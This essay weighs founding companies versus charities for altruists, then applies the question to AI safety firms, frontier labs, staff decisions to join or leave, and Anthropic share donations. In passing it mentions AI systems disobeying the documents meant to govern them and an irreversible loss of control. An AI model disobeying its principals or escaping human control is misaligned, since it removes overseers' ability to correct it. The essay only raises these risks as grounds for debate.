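*Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses people who have decided to found an organization and assume it should be a nonprofit. The writer argues that companies can grow larger, since few nonprofits manage to spend more than $30 million a year and plenty of companies do. Companies can also raise money from investors who would otherwise have spent it on things with little altruistic value, whereas a new charity often competes with other good charities for donors.

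Christiano also argues that customers impose a discipline that donors don't. People rarely complain about a free service, so an ineffective charity can carry on for years, but a company that makes something nobody wants will run out of money. He adds that founders at fast-growing companies learn a lot and meet useful people, which helps them even if they later return to nonprofit work. A nonprofit founder replied that all of this was true of founding a charity as well. Christiano gives no evidence that founders learn more at companies than at charities, so this part of his case is the weakest.

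The most detailed response came from a commenter with two pending offers. One was to become chief technology officer of Kaya Guides, a mental health charity. The other was from a program for founders who plan to donate what they make from a company, run by Ambitious Impact, an incubator that also helps people start charities. The commenter used past results to estimate what charity founders and startup founders might each achieve. The charity figures are the money raised, while the startup figures are the founder's donations plus, for health technology, the good done by the product.

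| Option | Bad outcome (5th percentile) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | $100,000 | $500,000 | $6 million |
| Startup | $0 | $2 million | $56 million |
| Health technology startup | $6 million | $14 million | $21 million |

The startup estimates must contain a mistake, because the commenter also gave $11 billion as the result that one startup in 20 would exceed, which would make the mean at least $550 million. The health figures depend on a guess that the product multiplies the value of the donations about fivefold. Even so, the comparison favors startups, and the post's author pointed out that it makes charities look better than they should. If a charity raises $6 million from a donor who would have given it to something equally good, the charity must do $6 million of good to make up for that loss, while a startup that spends ordinary investors' money has much less to make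 up for.

The commenter chose Kaya Guides anyway. The health startup didn't look meaningfully better once they adjusted for its unusual chance to pioneer a new treatment. They had also tried earning to give before, and it had left them too unhappy to work hard. Other commenters thought most effective altruists would be poor at finding customers and managing sales. One guessed that companies fail five or ten times as often as nonprofits. The author doubted that the gap was so large between equally ambitious projects. A charity's survival is also weak evidence that it is helping anyone.

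Investor pressure is a more serious problem for founders who hope to do good through the product. The commenter cited BetterHelp, an online therapy company whose prices had almost doubled in five years, and suspected that investors had demanded more profit once user numbers stopped growing. Higher prices shut out the people with the least money. The author replied that large companies rarely change direction sharply enough to destroy their impact, and that investors' demands often improve a company. Both can be right, because a company can raise its prices without changing direction.

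### Whether good intentions help

If investors can override a founder's intentions, how much do those intentions achieve? Brennan's *Beneficence Beyond Charity* (*Social Philosophy and Policy*, 2025) distinguishes benevolence, which is wanting to help, from beneficence, which is helping. Someone who donates to a useless charity out of kindness is only benevolent, while a mechanic who fixes cars for the money is beneficent. Brennan concludes that ordinary workers do a great deal for strangers, and that a person who earns $2 million over a lifetime has done more than $2 million of good for others.

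That figure is the value of what the worker produced, without subtracting what would have happened otherwise. If another mechanic would have fixed most of the cars, this one benefited the customers much less than their bills suggest. The mechanic also spends the $2 million on things that other people made. The mechanic's net contribution to others is therefore what the customers gained beyond the price they paid, minus what they would have gained anyway. Brennan grants that many donations to malaria charities do far more good than many ordinary trades.

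Christiano's points about social businesses are more useful to a founder. A charity has to please its donors, who may be wrong about what recipients need, while a social business has to please the recipients. But a social business pursues both profit and social benefit, and can measure only the profit. It can work out how much profit it loses by lowering a price but may not know whether the benefit was worth it, so an ordinary company might feed more poor people than a social business set up to feed them.

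Jessica Flanigan goes further in the same issue and defends profit maximization, a view she calls "somewhat unfashionable" in her abstract for the UArizona Freedom Center's *Justice, Law, and Capitalism Talk Series*. She argues that prices carry information about what people want, and that founders discard this information when they follow their own ideas of the good.

However, prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they want. Brennan's own example is a hamburger sold to a starving person for a profit of 10 cents and a gourmet one sold to a well-fed person for $10. A founder who follows profit alone will make the gourmet burger, but one who cares about hunger might feed the starving person instead, if the business can survive on 10 cents a burger and its owners allow it.

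## What the argument implies for AI companies

The opening of "Altruism and profit" doesn't mention AI companies, and OpenAI was founded more than two years later. The applications to AI come from other people, who have two kinds of company in mind. Some sell tools or research meant to make AI safer. Others build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, and hope to do it more safely than their rivals would.

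### Companies that sell safety

Manifund runs a website where donors fund charitable projects. Its *Don't default to nonprofit*, written primarily by Carol, advises people starting projects to help AI go well, many of whom assume their project should be a charity. Carol argues that a company is just another legal vehicle for doing good, because the seller and the customer share the value of anything worth buying.

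As with the water filter, people other than the buyer may benefit too. If a bank buys software that catches AI agents leaking customer data, the bank's customers benefit because their data stays private, but the software company can't charge them for it. Manifund accepts that companies earn money only from benefits they can withhold from people who don't pay.

Revenue also makes a project less dependent on grantmakers. AI safety groups have relied on a few trusted ones, and Manifund doubts that their number can grow a hundredfold even if the money does. A charity may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds to learn what donors think of it, while a company can learn within days whether anyone wants its product. Profits can also pay for later work. Much of the field's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune co-founding Facebook.

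Manifund thinks a charity's tax advantage is worth far less than an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold. An American taxed at 37% can give a charity $159 for what it would cost to give a company $100, so the tax deduction raises a project's funds by 59%. The extra chance of growth raises its expected size by 90%. This favors the company, but not by a wide margin, and only if the project does as much good per dollar when it is ten times larger.

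Manifund doesn't treat profit as proof of value. It lists several ways for companies to make money while doing harm:

- They can benefit their customers at other people's expense.
- They can sell addictive products.
- They can seek unearned income by bending regulation in their favor.
- They can stifle competition.

A safety company could do the third by lobbying for a law that makes its own test compulsory, whether or not the test works. Manifund also thinks charities are the clearer choice for published research, public advocacy, work for animals, and watchdogs that monitor AI developers. This list includes much of AI safety, so the advice applies to less of the field than the title suggests.

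A commenter who works at the grantmaker Longview agreed that founders should consider companies but thought the post understated the drawbacks. The commenter argued that very large profits and very large social benefits are both rare, and that a founder usually has to be obsessed with one of them to achieve it. The two goals will often require different choices, because the customers who can pay most are seldom the ones who most need help. If a company does a lot of good but earns little, the commenter added, it might as well have been a charity.

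That last step is hasty, because a company that merely breaks even leaves donors' money free for work that nobody can sell. The rest of the argument is plausible, but the commenter offered it as a general expectation and wanted to see data.

In reply to Carol, the same commenter pointed out that the money expected from AI fortunes weakens the case for a company. If grants become larger and faster, a founder gains less by avoiding grantmakers. Carol wasn't sure that grants would change this way. Grantmakers may hold back because they fear funding weak or harmful projects, and more money wouldn't remove that fear. A colleague at Manifund described waiting weeks or months while two funders each asked why the other wasn't paying.

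The commenter reasonably disputed the claim that grantmaking can't expand. By a rough count, venture capital firms invest $4 million to $8 million a year per employee, and one large AI safety funder gives away about $6 million per employee. If these figures are right, venture capital is bigger mainly because it employs more people, and charitable funders could hire more too.

A separate post calling for more startups devoted to AI alignment argued that the biggest opportunities often have the lowest chance of success. One reader objected that a higher chance of success always makes a project better, other things being equal. The reader also worried that founders, who have only one company, copy the risk appetite of investors who own shares in dozens.

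The second worry matters less for altruists, who can take more risk than other founders, provided that failure does no harm. One of the post's defenders suggested that alignment startups could pool a little of their stock, so that all would gain if one became enormous. The same person admitted that startups may chase whatever appeals to investors. They also expected many organizations to pretend to solve safety problems, but said that charities and governments do this as well.

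### Why nonprofits can't pay their owners

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. Donors usually can't see how well an organization helps people, so its founder may be tempted to cut corners and keep the savings, and the constraint reduces that temptation.

Eldar (2026), in *The Organization of Social Enterprise*, writes the founder's satisfaction as

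*vP* + *γq*

where *P* is the organization's earnings, *q* is the quality of its help, and *γ* is how much the founder cares about quality. The fraction of earnings that the founder can take, *v*, is 1 in a company and less than 1 in a nonprofit. Suppose a founder could save $100,000 by giving worse training, and would regret the loss of quality as much as losing $60,000. At a company, the founder gains $100,000 and cuts the training. At a nonprofit where *v* is 0.4, the founder would gain only $40,000, perhaps through a higher salary, and leaves the training alone.

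Earlier theories concluded that nonprofits always provide better help. Eldar finds an exception for founders who do business with the people they want to help. For example, a bakery owner who hires people who have been out of work for years sees what each of them can do and adjusts the training, and better-trained bakers also earn the bakery more money. In Eldar's model, if people's abilities vary a lot and the founder cares enough about quality, a company helps them as well as a nonprofit would. Such founders tend to help fewer people and accept only small donations, which signals to donors that they put quality first. When abilities vary little, or the founder cares less about quality, a nonprofit still provides better help.

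Eldar's reasoning, which uses workers and borrowers as examples, applies poorly to AI safety. A safety company sells to banks or AI developers, while most of the people it hopes to protect never deal with it. A developer that pays for a safety test may prefer a reassuring one to a strict one, and the testing company would earn more by providing the reassuring one. The old argument for nonprofits still seems strong here, which fits Manifund's view that watchdogs shouldn't take AI developers' money.

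Some founders choose a middle course, the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form. Manifund thinks it gives directors some protection from investors but does little to force them to put the public first.

### When the harm outweighs the profit

The main risk with a safety tool is that it does too little, whereas a frontier model could do great harm to people who never use it. Suppose a new model earns investors $20 billion after costs and gives its customers $80 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. It also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $200 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion, so the total expected return is minus $100 billion. Investors may still want to go ahead, because they can't lose more than they put in.

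If the added risk is one in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $20 billion and the total return rises to $80 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the added risk, which nobody knows well. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double-digit percentages. That estimate covers the technology as a whole, while the calculation requires the risk that one company adds.

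Developers often answer that someone else would build it anyway. Carlsmith thinks this is the only kind of argument that could justify trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with current knowledge. But being replaceable reduces the good a company does as well as the harm. If rivals would have done 90% of the company's work in the same way, a total return of minus $100 billion becomes minus $10 billion, which is still negative. For the company's work to do good, the rivals must also be more dangerous than the company.

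Even the 90% figure needs evidence about who would have taken the worker's or investor's place. For a worker, it would help to know how many nearly equal applicants the company turned away and whether they went to a rival. For an investor, some evidence comes from Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the company had marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. If one small buyer had stayed away, another would very probably have taken the shares. Anyone who bought later paid another shareholder, not Anthropic. An investor who backed the company in its first year can less easily claim to have made no difference.

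### Whether to join a frontier developer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, made the case for joining in an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025. He expected that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of people don't believe in the risks and would happily take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress but thought the overall result would be bad.

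Karnofsky thinks a leading company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and tell the public what the newest models can do. He compared this with campaigns for farm animals, which achieved more by pressing companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens than by seeking new laws. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in its success.

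Some people who worry about safety also help make models more capable, and Christiano agrees with critics that progress would be slower without them. His argument therefore holds only if the benefits he describes outweigh that contribution, and he doesn't estimate either.

Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but says he could rightly work there even if it didn't, as long as his own work helped. He joined to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledges the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey such documents. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety, and that owning its shares could make him reluctant to hurt its business. He agreed with the company that he could write freely about everything except his own work there, and says he will leave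 if he decides that joining was a mistake.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) grants that staff have real reasons to stay, especially insiders' information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He rejects the argument that America must develop the technology before China, and each company's belief that it alone would use it morally. He also warns about motivated reasoning, having spent years playing down the risks of work he loved.

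Bengio's case is stronger than a simple call to resign because he offers an alternative. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is also recruiting for LawZero, so he has an interest too, though a less lucrative one than an Anthropic shareholder's.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction. Chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown in the same few days, so it is hard to say how much of the attention was due to Coxon. The example suggests that a resignation can have effects beyond the loss of the employee's labor, though a twentieth resignation would probably attract less attention than the first.

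Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thinks politicians won't restrain AI as long as outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and he expects independent checks to help. Karnofsky hopes companies will inform the world themselves, but they have reasons to leave out bad news. Outside evaluators can find it only if the companies give them enough access.

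Neither side measures what one more person would achieve. Karnofsky imagines removing every worried person at once, but a researcher who moves to METR leaves the others in place. If Anthropic has many safety researchers and METR has few, the next one may be more useful at METR even if Karnofsky is right about the group. Someone like Carlsmith could be more useful at Anthropic, because his chosen task exists only inside a company that trains models.

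### How much money could reach charity

Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and created fortunes that could pay for a lot of charity. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. In January, Fortune (2026) reported the pledge and cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion, based on the offer price in November.

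About half of the staff also take part in a program for donating shares, and the company adds shares of its own. Canelakes estimates the size of these gifts and of a separate fund that Anthropic created. The table converts these estimates to the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable for payments as of late November |
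| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | Three for each share from longer-serving staff, one from newer staff |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding; founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

The total is about $248 billion and changes with the share price. Spending it well will take time. Pollard quotes Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

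These sums are a weak guide for someone deciding whether to join now. The founders received their shares when the company was worth little, while a new employee's shares start near the market price. The matching program still helps, because if a new employee gives $100,000 of shares and the company matches them, charities receive $200,000.

Donations also have to be weighed against any harm the company does. If each donated dollar does a dollar's worth of good, an added risk of about one in 800 of the hypothetical $200 trillion catastrophe would cancel out the entire $248 billion. If each dollar does $5 of good, it would take an added risk of about one in 160. Anyone who thinks Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely can count the donations as a further benefit.

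### Christiano's own choices

Christiano led alignment at OpenAI, where Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Companies use the method to make chatbots more helpful as well as safer, so safety work can be hard to separate from product development. He was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

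On September 9, 2026, the day Coxon announced his resignation, Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control over AI. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion," and he hoped to contribute expertise to the committee's oversight.

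These reasons concern the dangers Christiano saw in 2026 and aren't evidence that "Altruism and profit" guided his career. His position also differs from that of the employees Bengio addressed, because a board member who oversees safety isn't hired to make the models more capable. In September, Christiano wrote that by joining the board he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the public should judge every developer by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. In November, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that AI developers should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.
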